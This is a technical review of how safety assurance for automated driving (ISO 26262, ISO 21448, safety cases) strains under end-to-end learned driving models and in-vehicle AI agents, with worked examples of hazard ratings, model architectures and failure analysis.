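# End-to-end learned control and AI agents as challenges to safety assurance for automated driving

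## How safety is assured in conventional automotive software

Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. For conventional car software, engineers usually begin by specifying what the software must do. They then divide it into components, build them, and check each one against its part of the specification. This method is poorly suited to end-to-end learned control and AI agents, which are now entering vehicles.

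An end-to-end driving model is trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. It replaces the older modular pipeline, in which separately specified parts handle perception, prediction, planning and control. A vehicle agent is in-vehicle software, built on a language model, that interprets goals, keeps memory, plans steps or calls tools (other programs it can operate). For example, a passenger might ask for a charging stop near a restaurant, and the agent would search, compare the results and change the route.

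An "acceptably safe" system can still carry some risk. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when its risk falls below the level that society tolerates in that setting. Automotive standards express the same idea as the "absence of unreasonable risk".

### Driver assistance, automated driving and the operational design domain

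A safety argument has much more to carry when nobody is watching the road. SAE International, an engineering society, therefore sorts vehicles into six levels according to who does what. ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, uses the scale in its standard ISO 21448:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
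|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Driver assistance systems (Levels 1 and 2) help to steer, brake or accelerate while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. An automated driving system (ADS), which begins at Level 3, performs the whole driving task within set limits and without human supervision. A Level 3 user may look away from the road but must take over driving when the system prompts them to.

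The "limited" conditions in the table make up the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which engineers design a system. An ODD might be divided highways in daylight without snow. When the car is about to leave its ODD, or ice blocks a sensor, either a person takes over or the system brings the car to what ISO calls a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. Safety claims also apply only within the ODD. The National Academies committee points out that the usual engineering approach succeeds only where a system operates in surroundings similar to those its designers considered.

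### From hazard to test under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the car industry's voluntary standard for functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), written for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, is a public worked example of the standard's early stages. It analyses a generic system that steers continuously to keep a car on a path within its lane.

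The work starts with a hazard analysis. The analysts listed the system's functions and used a set of prompts to identify how each could malfunction. For example, the function that calculates how much steering will bring the car back to its path might output too little steering, the right amount in the wrong direction, or a constant value regardless of where the car is. The analysts asked what each malfunction would do to the vehicle, then added hazards using a second method, which examines when a control command becomes unsafe. They identified five hazards: too little steering correction, too much steering correction, unexpected loss of the function, a faulty handover between driver and system, and interference with other vehicle systems.

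Each hazard then gets a rating built from three judgements. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones). Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous; the analysts gave E4 to situations that fill more than a tenth of operating time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects whether the driver or other people nearby could still avoid the harm, with C3 meaning that they would find it difficult or impossible. A lookup table converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, where D demands the most rigour. Below A sits "QM", for which ordinary quality management is enough. From class 1 upward on each scale, the table amounts to adding the class numbers:

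- S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D
- 9 gives ASIL C
- 8 gives ASIL B
- 7 gives ASIL A
- 6 or less gives QM

A car travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway may leave the road and hit something rigid if its steering correction is too weak and the driver is not paying attention. Becker and colleagues rated this S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. If the driver could easily correct the error (C1), with the same severity and exposure, the three numbers would add up to 8 instead of 10 and the rating would drop to ASIL B. Engineers rate the hazard in many situations, 48 in this study, and assign it the highest rating that results.

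Much of the rating depends on the human driver. Four of the five hazards were rated ASIL B in Level 2 systems whose design keeps the driver engaged, but ASIL D in Level 2 systems whose drivers might stop paying attention and at every higher level of automation. The fifth, excessive steering, was rated D in every case. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on how to judge controllability in automated vehicles. Because some Level 4 and 5 designs have no steering wheel or pedals, they assumed the worst controllability class, C3, for both levels.

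A safety goal is something the system must achieve to avoid a hazard, such as preventing excessive steering that takes the car out of its lane, and it inherits the hazard's ASIL. The analysts traced 1,005 possible causes of violations of the five goals. They then wrote 47 functional safety requirements, which inherit the goals' ASILs, and assigned them to parts of the system such as the control module, lane sensors, power supply and communication links.

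In one example from that analysis, electromagnetic interference corrupts the speed signal that travels from the brake system to the lane-centering module. The module then commands too much steering, and the car leaves its lane. To prevent this, an engineer can require an error-detecting code on the signal so that the module detects and ignores corrupted messages. A tester can later inject the same corruption during a drive and check whether the car stays in its lane. If it does not, engineers can use the record to trace the failed test back to the requirement, the goal and the hazard.

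ISO 26262 arranges requirements, implementation and testing as a V. Down the left side, engineers refine requirements into a system design, then into component designs and finally code. Up the right side, they test the components, the assembled system and the complete vehicle, each against the specification at the same level on the left. This arrangement is meant to catch errors early, when they are cheap to fix. Testing is still incomplete. Becker and colleagues offered seven example scenarios and described them as a small fraction of those a real system might need.

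ISO is preparing a third edition of the standard to replace the 2018 edition. By 14 October 2026, it had a draft international standard of Part 8, which covers supporting processes.

### Hazards in which nothing is broken

Engineers can follow all of these steps and still build a dangerous car, because the process is designed to find departures from the intended behaviour, on the assumption that the intended behaviour is safe. That assumption was reasonable for a brake controller but is less so for a system that has to interpret a street. According to *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), the industry recognised that ISO 26262 did not cover a class of problems in which a driving system represents its surroundings incorrectly.

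ISO 21448 addresses that class. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), defined as the absence of unreasonable risk when nothing has malfunctioned but the design falls short. ISO gives the example of a car on a highway whose automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The camera and processor work and the code runs as written, but the system can't tell signs from vehicles well enough in that spot. ISO calls such a weakness a performance insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it, here whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, a triggering condition. The specification can also be at fault. If it omits an uncommon road sign, a system that meets it perfectly will still mishandle that sign.

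SOTIF work is largely a search for triggering conditions. When engineers find one, they can improve the function, restrict where it operates or hand control back to the driver. They evaluate the system in known hazardous scenarios and then estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones. For that they need an acceptance criterion, perhaps an accident rate drawn from traffic statistics, and a target that would show they had met it, such as a set number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. Those hours sample conditions that nobody has fully specified, whereas an ISO 26262 test such as fault injection checks a written requirement. ISO lists the 2022 edition of the SOTIF standard, too, as due for revision.

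### The safety case and the 4+1 principles

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes the common form, in which a top claim rests on smaller claims, these rest on evidence, and an argument justifies each step. The hazard analysis, requirements and test results from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 serve as evidence. Unlike a set of completed checklists, a safety case includes the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, so a critic can accept every test result and still dispute that the results support the claim. Such arguments are harder to build and judge for learned systems.

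Standards for aircraft, railways and cars use different terms, but Hawkins, Habli and Kelly found that they share a few underlying ideas. Their paper, *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, presents these as four principles plus one that applies to the other four.

Principle 1 is to write safety requirements that address the specific ways software could contribute to a hazard. Some medical infusion pumps registered one keystroke as several, so a rate of 10 mL an hour could become 100. Developers given only a general requirement that the software be correct could overlook this failure.

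Principle 2 is to preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them into detail. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its designers had sensibly required that certain braking devices work only on the ground, and the detailed software defined "on the ground" by a set of measurements. The spoilers, wing panels that help slow an aircraft, would deploy only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft touched down banked to one side, so only one gear carried weight, and its wheel skimmed over the water without spinning fast enough. The software met its specification, but the aircraft ran off the runway and two people died.

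Principle 3 is to show that the software satisfies its requirements. Hawkins and colleagues cite the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose descent engines probably shut down too early because of a software error. Testing had not adequately covered brief, misleading signals from the touchdown sensors.

Principle 4 is to look for hazardous behaviour that the design has introduced, including behaviour that no requirement covers. On a Boeing 777, the software correctly ignored a failed accelerometer and used a backup, but a restart erased its record of the failure. When the backup failed, years after the original fault, the software used the broken sensor again, and the crew had to disengage the autopilot and override automatic commands.

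The "plus one" principle is that the strength of the evidence should match the software's contribution to risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, an independent hard-wired system backs up the computerised reactor protection, so the software needs less evidence than it would alone. In cars, the strength of evidence required depends on the software's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

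Practice follows some of the principles more closely than others. Hawkins and colleagues judged that the standards they examined handle Principle 3 well. Those standards gave the least attention to Principle 4, which calls for analysing the software itself for hazards. Engineers keep good records of which requirement came from which, but are weaker at recording why. These weaknesses predate the use of neural networks to steer vehicles.

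### What the principles take for granted

All of this rests on assumptions about software. The most basic is that people can specify the behaviour they want, at least well enough to say when the software has gone wrong. Without a specification, there is nothing to check the software against under Principle 3. Engineers must also be able to divide the behaviour into parts, because a requirement on the lane sensor makes sense only if there is a lane sensor with its own function and a measurable output. Principle 4 relies on inspection. The flaw in the Boeing software, for example, lay in a design decision that a reviewer could in principle have read, understood and questioned. Testers must also be able to reproduce their results. If the car stays in its lane during a fault-injection test, this counts as evidence because engineers expect the software to respond the same way when that fault occurs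 on the road.

Conventional software meets these assumptions only approximately. In the Warsaw accident, the specification was inadequate, but investigators could identify the two conditions that kept the spoilers closed, and a programmer could rewrite them. All four assumptions are much harder to meet when a model learns its behaviour from data. ISO 21448 already partly relaxes the first by treating an incomplete specification as a source of hazards to manage, and ISO singles out machine learning as an area where such hazards matter.

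## How end-to-end driving models work and what can be inspected inside them

A learned driving system's design determines how far it departs from those four assumptions. "End-to-end" once meant a network that turned camera pixels straight into steering commands. The term now covers much more, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Many current systems keep internal structure, such as tracked objects or a map of the surroundings, and count as end-to-end because their training ties that structure to the final driving plan. An assessor therefore needs to know what the internal parts output and whether the car's motion depends on those outputs.

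Suppose a car is following a cyclist down a narrow street, and the cyclist moves out to pass a parked van. The car has to either slow down and stay behind or steer wide. Designs differ a great deal in how they turn camera images into steering commands.

### Four routes from camera to steering

In a modular pipeline, perception software combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a map of free space and a list of objects, which might include a cyclist 18 metres ahead, moving left. Prediction software estimates where the cyclist will go next, planning software chooses a path and speed, and control software converts these into steering and braking. Many of these parts now contain neural networks, but engineers fix the format of the data passed between them. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) explain that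 fixed interfaces let engineers assure each part separately and update one without rechecking the rest, provided the updated part meets its specification. They also think this approach is reaching its limits. What the cyclist does depends partly on what the car does, so newer designs pass information between prediction and planning in both directions. The car can then drive badly even when every value passed between them is within its permitted range.

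Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, removed the interfaces. Their network at NVIDIA took an image from one front camera and output a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The number is zero on a straight road, negative for a left turn and positive for a right turn. The network had about 250,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its early layers mainly extracted visual features and its later layers mainly controlled steering, but the researchers could not clearly separate the two. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. It did not control speed, so it could not have slowed for the cyclist.

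*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, a jointly trained model that brings back parts with recognisable functions. The model converts images from several cameras into a bird's-eye-view grid of learned features. Separate parts then track road users, map the lanes, forecast movements and predict which patches of road will be occupied. Information passes between them mainly as "queries", which are lists of numbers that get their meaning from training. The planner combines the query for the car itself with the grid and a route command (left, right or forward), and outputs points for the car to drive through. A final calculation moves those points away from patches predicted to be occupied. An engineer could display the cyclist as a tracked object, a set of forecast paths and an occupied patch.

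A vision-language-action model takes images and text and produces driving actions, often with written reasoning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one whose inputs are camera images, the car's recent motion and, optionally, a navigation instruction. A language model first generates a short explanation, perhaps that the car should slow down because a cyclist is moving out around a van. A second network, the trajectory decoder, then refines random numbers in ten steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, spaced a tenth of a second apart. Equations of vehicle motion turn these into a path for a controller to follow. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds. Because the decoder starts from random numbers, two runs on the same scene can give different paths unless engineers fix the starting values.

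### Training by imitation and by reward

The learned designs above all rely on imitation learning, in which engineers train a model to reproduce recorded expert actions. Bojarski and colleagues collected about 72 hours of video, paired with the steering of the person at the wheel. They kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, and included extra frames from curves so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight. For each image, the network output a steering value and the training software measured its error. The software then adjusted the parameters to reduce the average squared error:

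L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is the recorded steering value, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output, θ is the set of network parameters and N is the number of images. Good human driving contains few examples of recovery from a mistake, so a network trained only on such driving would gradually drift off the road. The researchers therefore added images shifted or rotated to mimic a badly placed car, and paired each with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.

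Alpamayo-R1 learns to imitate explanations as well as actions. Its loss is:

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(Reason, a | o)]

In this formula, o is what the sensors recorded, Reason is a reference explanation, a is the human driver's sequence of accelerations and curvatures, and π_θ is the probability that the model gives to that explanation and sequence together. E is the average over the training examples. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, while a probability of 0.05 gives about 3. Neither this formula nor the steering one has a term for traffic rules or collisions, so any caution the model shows towards cyclists has to come from the recorded examples.

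Reinforcement learning scores the model's own output and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a simulator, that output moves a virtual car, the simulator generates the next view, and the cycle repeats. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes a training loop of this kind, in which the driving software receives rewards or penalties for its actions. The loop also uses a "Critic", a model that evaluates driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists the Critic's criteria, including safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth progress through turns and comfortable braking, but does not give their weights.

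NVIDIA has published its reward for Alpamayo-R1, although there the reward applies to outputs that the model generates for recorded scenes, and the simulator serves for evaluation. The model produces several outputs for one scene and each receives a reward r. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each to get an "advantage" A, and then weights each output by exp(βA), divided by the sum of these values for the group. The constant β sets how strongly training favours the best outputs. If two outputs earn rewards of 1 and 3, their advantages are −1 and +1, and with β = 1 their weights are about 0.12 and 0.88. Training raises the probability of each output in proportion to its weight, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that imitation produced. The reward has three parts:

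- **Reasoning quality:** another AI model compares the explanation with a reference explanation and scores it from 0 to 5.
- **Consistency:** the output earns 1 if the explanation matches the planned path in both steering and speed, and 0 otherwise.
- **Path quality:** the output loses reward for distance from the human driver's path, for a collision with an obstacle, and for jerk, meaning abrupt changes in acceleration.

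Imitation thus remains part of the reward. The collision term discourages collisions during training but does not rule them out on the road, so it is not a safety requirement in the ISO 26262 sense. Guan and colleagues conclude from earlier work that reinforcement learning is most useful as an addition to imitation, particularly for teaching a model to recover from its own errors.

### Readable outputs and the quantities the planner uses

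An assessor can check any readable quantity, such as the reported distance to the cyclist, against a separate measurement. The four designs differ greatly in how much can be checked this way.

| Design | What an assessor can read and test | What determines the path |
|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline | Object positions and speeds, free-space map, predicted movements, planned path | The same objects, map and predictions |
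| Pixels-to-steering network | Steering value; pictures of internal activity | Learned features |
| UniAD | Tracked objects, lane map, forecast movements, occupied patches, planned points | Learned features and queries, then an adjustment using the occupied patches |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Written reasoning, planned accelerations and curvatures, resulting path | Learned features from the images, recent motion and reasoning |

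The last column matters because a correct readable output may have had no influence on the plan. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) describes a network with a shared trunk and two branches, one that outputs vehicle controls and another that outputs a model of the surroundings. The second branch could show a cyclist in exactly the right place on the dashboard, but the controls come from the first branch, and the trunk might represent the cyclist poorly for that purpose.

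Engineers can test this by altering a readable quantity and checking whether the plan changes. If they delete the cyclist from the object list of a modular pipeline, the planner has no other record of it and will plan as though the lane were clear. Deleting the cyclist from the display branch of the two-branch network would not change the controls.

UniAD falls in between. Hu and colleagues show a case in which the planned path stayed reasonable although the tracking part had missed objects or misjudged their direction. This tolerance of errors is good for the driving, but it means that either a good or a bad result in a test of the tracker is weak evidence about the planner. The occupied patches, however, affect the path directly. In one comparison, adding the adjustment that uses them cut the rate of collisions within three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%, while the average distance from the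 human driver's path at three seconds rose from 1.76 to 1.81 metres.

In Alpamayo-R1, the decoder receives both image features and the written reasoning. Removing a cyclist from the text might or might not change the planned path, so even accurate text does not establish why a car slowed down.

An assessor can test little of the pixels-to-steering network except its output. Bojarski and colleagues visualised the activity in its first two layers. The resulting pictures clearly showed the outline of an unpaved road, although nobody had labelled road outlines for the network, and showed mostly noise for a forest with no road. This suggests that the network had learned something relevant to steering. An assessor can't use the pictures as a pass/fail test, however, because nobody has specified how clear the outline must be for the steering to be safe.

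### Waymo's hybrid

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a design that passes on both learned features and explicit objects. It has a fast path and a slow path. The fast path is an encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces objects and their attributes, along with embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers that can carry detail the object list leaves out. The slow path is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and tuned on its own driving data. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle ahead, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but the slow path can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial judgement to drive alone.

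Both paths feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. *ML at Waymo*, a conference presentation by Waymo's head of machine-learning platform (Tsui, 2026), shows objects, sensor embeddings and embeddings from the vision-language model among the data that pass between these components. During training, error signals can travel back through the whole model, as they do in UniAD. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce the behaviour of large "teacher" models. Tests of a teacher therefore can't replace tests of the student that drives the car.

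The decoder receives embeddings as well as objects, so an accurate object list does not show what the decoder relied on. Waymo's cars have a separate onboard layer that checks proposed paths, and such a layer can compare a path against explicit objects and road elements. The accuracy of the list therefore matters for safety even when the path came mostly from the embeddings.

### One trained whole or retained structure

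Developers disagree about how much of this structure a driving system needs. One argument for training the system as a whole is that fixed interfaces lose information. A box labelled "cyclist", for example, omits a glance over the shoulder that might warn of a swerve. Bojarski and colleagues argued that people choose intermediate goals such as lane detection because they are easy to interpret, and that optimising them does not guarantee the best driving. Joint training seems to help. In *UniTeD* (2026), a model that learned perception and planning together scored 2.8 points higher on a planning benchmark than one that kept them separate.

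Alex Kendall is chief executive of Wayve, which supplies driving software to carmakers. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall describes Wayve's system as one large network from sensor inputs to motion. Kendall says it adapts quickly to new countries, vehicles and sensor types because Wayve trains it on data from many of each. The company gave journalists rides in a Nissan in Tokyo four months after first driving there. Kendall thinks that good tools now exist for studying such networks, and that it is naive to expect to trace a complex machine's action to a single line of code. Kendall also warns that hybrids of rules and learning often combine the weaknesses of both.

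End-to-end learning also has an economic appeal. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman says that companies using it need fewer people to label objects and fewer programmers to write the code between modules.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, who work at the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, argue for structure in statistical terms. They divide a model's error into bias, which arises when the design is too restricted to represent reality, and variance, which arises when the model fits its training examples but fails on new ones. An explicit model of the surroundings adds some bias because it leaves things out, but it also reduces variance, so a developer who removes it needs enormous amounts of driving data to compensate.

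Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz illustrate the effort involved with a hypothetical system that fails once per million hours and needs to improve tenfold. Suppose the failures come from 1,000 rare situations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any hour. Engineers would have to fix about 900 of them. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would encounter about one of these situations a day at first, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that the work would take around three years. Their assumptions imply more than six years, because the fleet would encounter unfixed situations less often as more were fixed. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether real rare events are distributed this way.

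They also argue that a readable side branch helps the network learn. A camera captures a tractor at the roadside far more often than one directly ahead, and a branch that must detect every vehicle can learn from both. UniAD's results support this only in part, because the added structure helped only when it was connected to the planner. The planner alone had a collision rate of 0.77%. A version with separate output branches for each task had a rate of 0.94%, and the full design, in which the other parts feed the planner, had a rate of 0.43%. Even connected structure may not be essential. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) describes a model without UniAD's costly modules and manual 3D labels that had a collision rate at three seconds of 0.43%, against UniAD's 0.71%. All these results are open-loop, meaning that researchers compared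 the plans with recorded driving, so the plans could not change what happened next.

Waymo has moved partway towards its rivals. It favours fewer, larger models over many specialised ones, and according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo, Tesla and Wayve all now train their driving models end to end. But Waymo rejects designs that go from raw pixels to steering commands with nothing explicit in between, because engineers would struggle to understand their failures. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo had found that such designs were not safe enough for an operation of its size. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies pursuing such designs, and notes that the standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo because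 of its long head start.

Waymo has not supported that judgement with test results for the design it rejected. Its crash record comes from a complete system with lidar, detailed maps and path checks, so it can't isolate the effect of the architecture. Wayve's rapid arrival in Tokyo is evidence of adaptability but doesn't establish a low rate of serious failures. Even advocates of end-to-end learning call for safety measures beyond the network itself. Kendall says that Wayve's architecture must be functionally safe and support a safety case. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* promotes unified models from sensor input to path, but also recommends guardrails and measures of the model's uncertainty.

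## Why requirements, component ratings and code checks do not carry over

One hazard in automated driving is that a car on a city street does not stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. The conventional process turns a hazard like this into smaller requirements, each for a part that engineers can test. An end-to-end model removes many of those parts, so engineers can no longer test the requirements written for them.

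### One hazard in two designs

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and can brake at 7 m/s². Engineers working on a modular pipeline might allow 0.3 seconds for the tracker to confirm that a new object is a pedestrian, 0.1 seconds for the planner to command braking and 0.2 seconds for brake pressure to build. The stopping distance is then:

d = vt + v²/2a = (13.9 × 0.6) + (13.9² / 14) ≈ 8.3 + 13.8 ≈ 22 metres

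With a margin of 2 metres, the perception software must detect a partly visible pedestrian at 24 metres. If a test shows that the tracker takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3, the car will travel another 2.8 metres. That is more than the margin, and the engineers know which part to fix.

Sometimes the van will hide the pedestrian until the car is only 15 metres away. A better camera would not help then, and the car must already be going more slowly. Setting 0.6v + v²/14 equal to 13 metres gives a speed of about 9.9 m/s, so the planner also needs a requirement to pass such a van at no more than about 36 km/h.

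| Requirement in the modular pipeline | Counterpart in an end-to-end model |
|---|---|
| Stop before reaching the pedestrian | The same requirement, tested on the whole car |
| Detect a partly visible pedestrian at 24 m | None, unless the model has a readable object list that its path depends on |
| Confirm the track within 0.3 s | None, because no output marks the moment of detection |
| Command braking within 0.1 s of confirmation | None, because there is no confirmation to start the clock |
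| Pass a van that hides the roadside at 36 km/h or less | Testable as behaviour, but no written rule to review |
| Build brake pressure in 0.2 s and slow at 7 m/s² | Unchanged |

Engineers could combine the tracking and planning delays into one requirement, that the model command hard braking within 0.4 seconds of the pedestrian's first appearance, and test it in any given scene. But if the command takes 0.9 seconds, they cannot tell from the result whether the model represented the pedestrian too weakly, forecast the wrong movement or learned to brake late. The usual remedy is more training, which can also change the car's behaviour in other scenes.

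Engineers can measure a distance and a delay for UniAD's built-in tracker. But because UniAD's planner can tolerate tracking errors, the 24-metre requirement no longer serves the same purpose as it did in the pipeline.

### Code checks applied to trained weights

According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), ISO 26262 explicitly requires evidence about individual software components, including their safety requirements, unit verification and integration tests. Engineers can still run most of these checks on a neural network, but the results mean much less.

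Traceability links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise that code. An engineer can follow the 24-metre requirement to a particular function and read it. In a trained network, no identifiable group of weights corresponds to the requirement. Engineers can link the requirement to recordings of pedestrians near vans, a reward term that penalises collisions, and scenario tests. Those links document what the developers wanted the model to learn, and the tests check whether it did in a sample of scenarios.

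A unit test runs a small piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with expected ones. For example, a function that calculates braking distance should return 13.8 metres for the car above. Engineers can also run one layer of a network by itself, but nobody has specified what it should output for a half-hidden pedestrian. Testing the layer can confirm that the software does its arithmetic correctly, but the smallest unit that can be tested against an expected safety behaviour may be the entire model.

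Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. For ASIL D software, ISO 26262 highly recommends a demanding version in which tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if a pedestrian is confirmed and is less than 24 metres ahead", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. Code that no test reaches suggests a missing test or a function that nobody asked for.

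A neural network performs largely the same multiplications and additions on every image, so one photograph of an empty road could run almost every line of its code. Testers could therefore reach nearly complete statement coverage without testing the network on any images of pedestrians. Many networks contain something like branches, because some units output zero whenever their input is negative. But 1,000 such units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) combinations of "on" and "off", and no requirement identifies which are safe.

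Separation keeps a fault in one component from spreading to another. In a modular pipeline, engineers can stop the traffic-sign reader from overwriting the pedestrian tracker's memory, then rate and update the two separately. If they cannot show this separation, ISO 26262 requires them to develop both to the higher rating. An end-to-end model may use the same weights for signs and pedestrians, so retraining it on a new road sign could change how it responds to people. The whole model therefore takes the highest rating that any of its functions needs.

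ISO 26262 also lets engineers split a demanding rating between redundant parts. If A counts as 1 and D as 4, the parts' ratings must add up to the original, so an ASIL D requirement can become B and B, C and A, or D and QM. The parts must be sufficiently independent. A camera-based tracker and a separate radar-based emergency brake might qualify. Two output branches of one network would not, because a weakness in their shared features could make both miss the pedestrian. Even two separate networks could fail together if they were trained on the same recordings and those contained few people emerging from behind vans.

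A more promising design pairs the learned model with conventional software. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks an AI component against formally specified limits and triggers a safe state when the component breaks them. Part of the safety argument can then rest on software that engineers know how to verify. In the pedestrian case, the monitor would also need its own reliable evidence that somebody is there.

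### Gaps under the assurance principles

The assurance argument that individual checks support has become weaker. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse why autonomous AI systems fall short of the integrity that engineers can establish for conventional safety-critical systems. They look for the causes in the uncertainty of the assurance argument itself. They conclude that extending conventional methods and combining them in one framework may help reduce the gaps.

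Each of the principles that Hawkins and colleagues set out is hard to apply to the pedestrian example. Under Principle 1, requirements must address the hazard. Engineers can require the car to stop for pedestrians, but they cannot list every way a pedestrian might look, such as a person carrying a mattress or a child crouching to pick up a ball.

Principle 2, preserving the intent of a requirement as engineers add detail, is awkward to apply to machine learning, where much of the detail consists of recordings and a reward. Suppose the recorded drivers usually passed parked vans at 50 km/h and nobody stepped out. Imitation learning will favour 50 km/h over 36, and the intent will be lost even though every training example accurately records what a competent driver did.

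Under Principle 3, scenario tests can show that the car stops in the tested scenes, but nobody can read the model's logic to extend that result to other scenes. Principle 4 calls for a search for hazardous behaviour that the design introduced, but a reviewer cannot find such behaviour by reading the model's weights. The "plus one" principle is also harder to satisfy, because a higher ASIL brings stricter coding rules and coverage targets, which improve the software that runs the network but add little confidence that the network will brake.

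### A hazard in a part without an integrity rating

Ratings can mislead even where a part has clear boundaries. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) studies perception software that helps decide whether a driver may use a hands-off assistance feature. In the paper's case, the feature's operational design domain includes a motorway but not a similar road beside it. The software wrongly places the car on the motorway, so the system offers the feature and the driver accepts. The car then follows an incorrectly calculated path out of its lane and hits a vehicle or object.

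The researchers, from the chipmaker Qualcomm, first applied ISO 26262. They rated the unintended activation 2 for severity, exposure and controllability (S2, E2, C2). These ratings add up to 6, which gives QM, or ordinary quality management. The driver was responsible for using the feature in the right place, so the researchers recorded no safety goal that needed special measures. When they analysed the same situation under ISO 21448, severity and controllability were again 2, but because both were above zero, the remaining risk had to be assessed further.

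Abbaspour and colleagues use this contrast to argue that engineers should not exempt QM-rated AI components from SOTIF analysis. Their evidence is a hypothetical worked example, in which they assumed that the remaining risk exceeded the acceptable level and did not measure how often such activations occur. The example still shows that a QM rating does not rule out a hazard, because the accident happens without a malfunction.

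The inference is harder to examine in an end-to-end model. The model's classification of the road as a motorway might exist only as learned features, and then there would be no separate component to rate or select for further analysis.

### Adapting failure analysis

Engineers commonly use two methods to find weak points in a design. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they consider how each part could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

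Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025), in *HySAFE-AI*, argue that both methods fit large learned models poorly. The methods assume that failures are distinct and that an analyst can trace causes from one event to the next. A learned model represents a scene across many continuous values, so its errors vary in degree, and its behaviour depends on the sequence of inputs. A conventional fault tree for the pedestrian accident would show the whole driving model as one box.

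The researchers, all at NVIDIA, tried to analyze the model's internal workings. They built a reference design from two published generative driving models and divided it into stages, including an encoder that compresses camera images, a denoiser that refines the compressed scene and a trajectory planner. They then matched standard FMEA prompts to failures of AI models. For example, an "incorrect value" from the denoiser could be a phantom pedestrian on a highway.

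In their FMEA, each failure gets a score from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and the three scores are multiplied to give a risk priority number. Phantom objects caused by storing the network's internal values at reduced precision scored 9 × 7 × 4 = 252. So did mispredicted movement of other road users, the entry closest to the case of the pedestrian behind the van.

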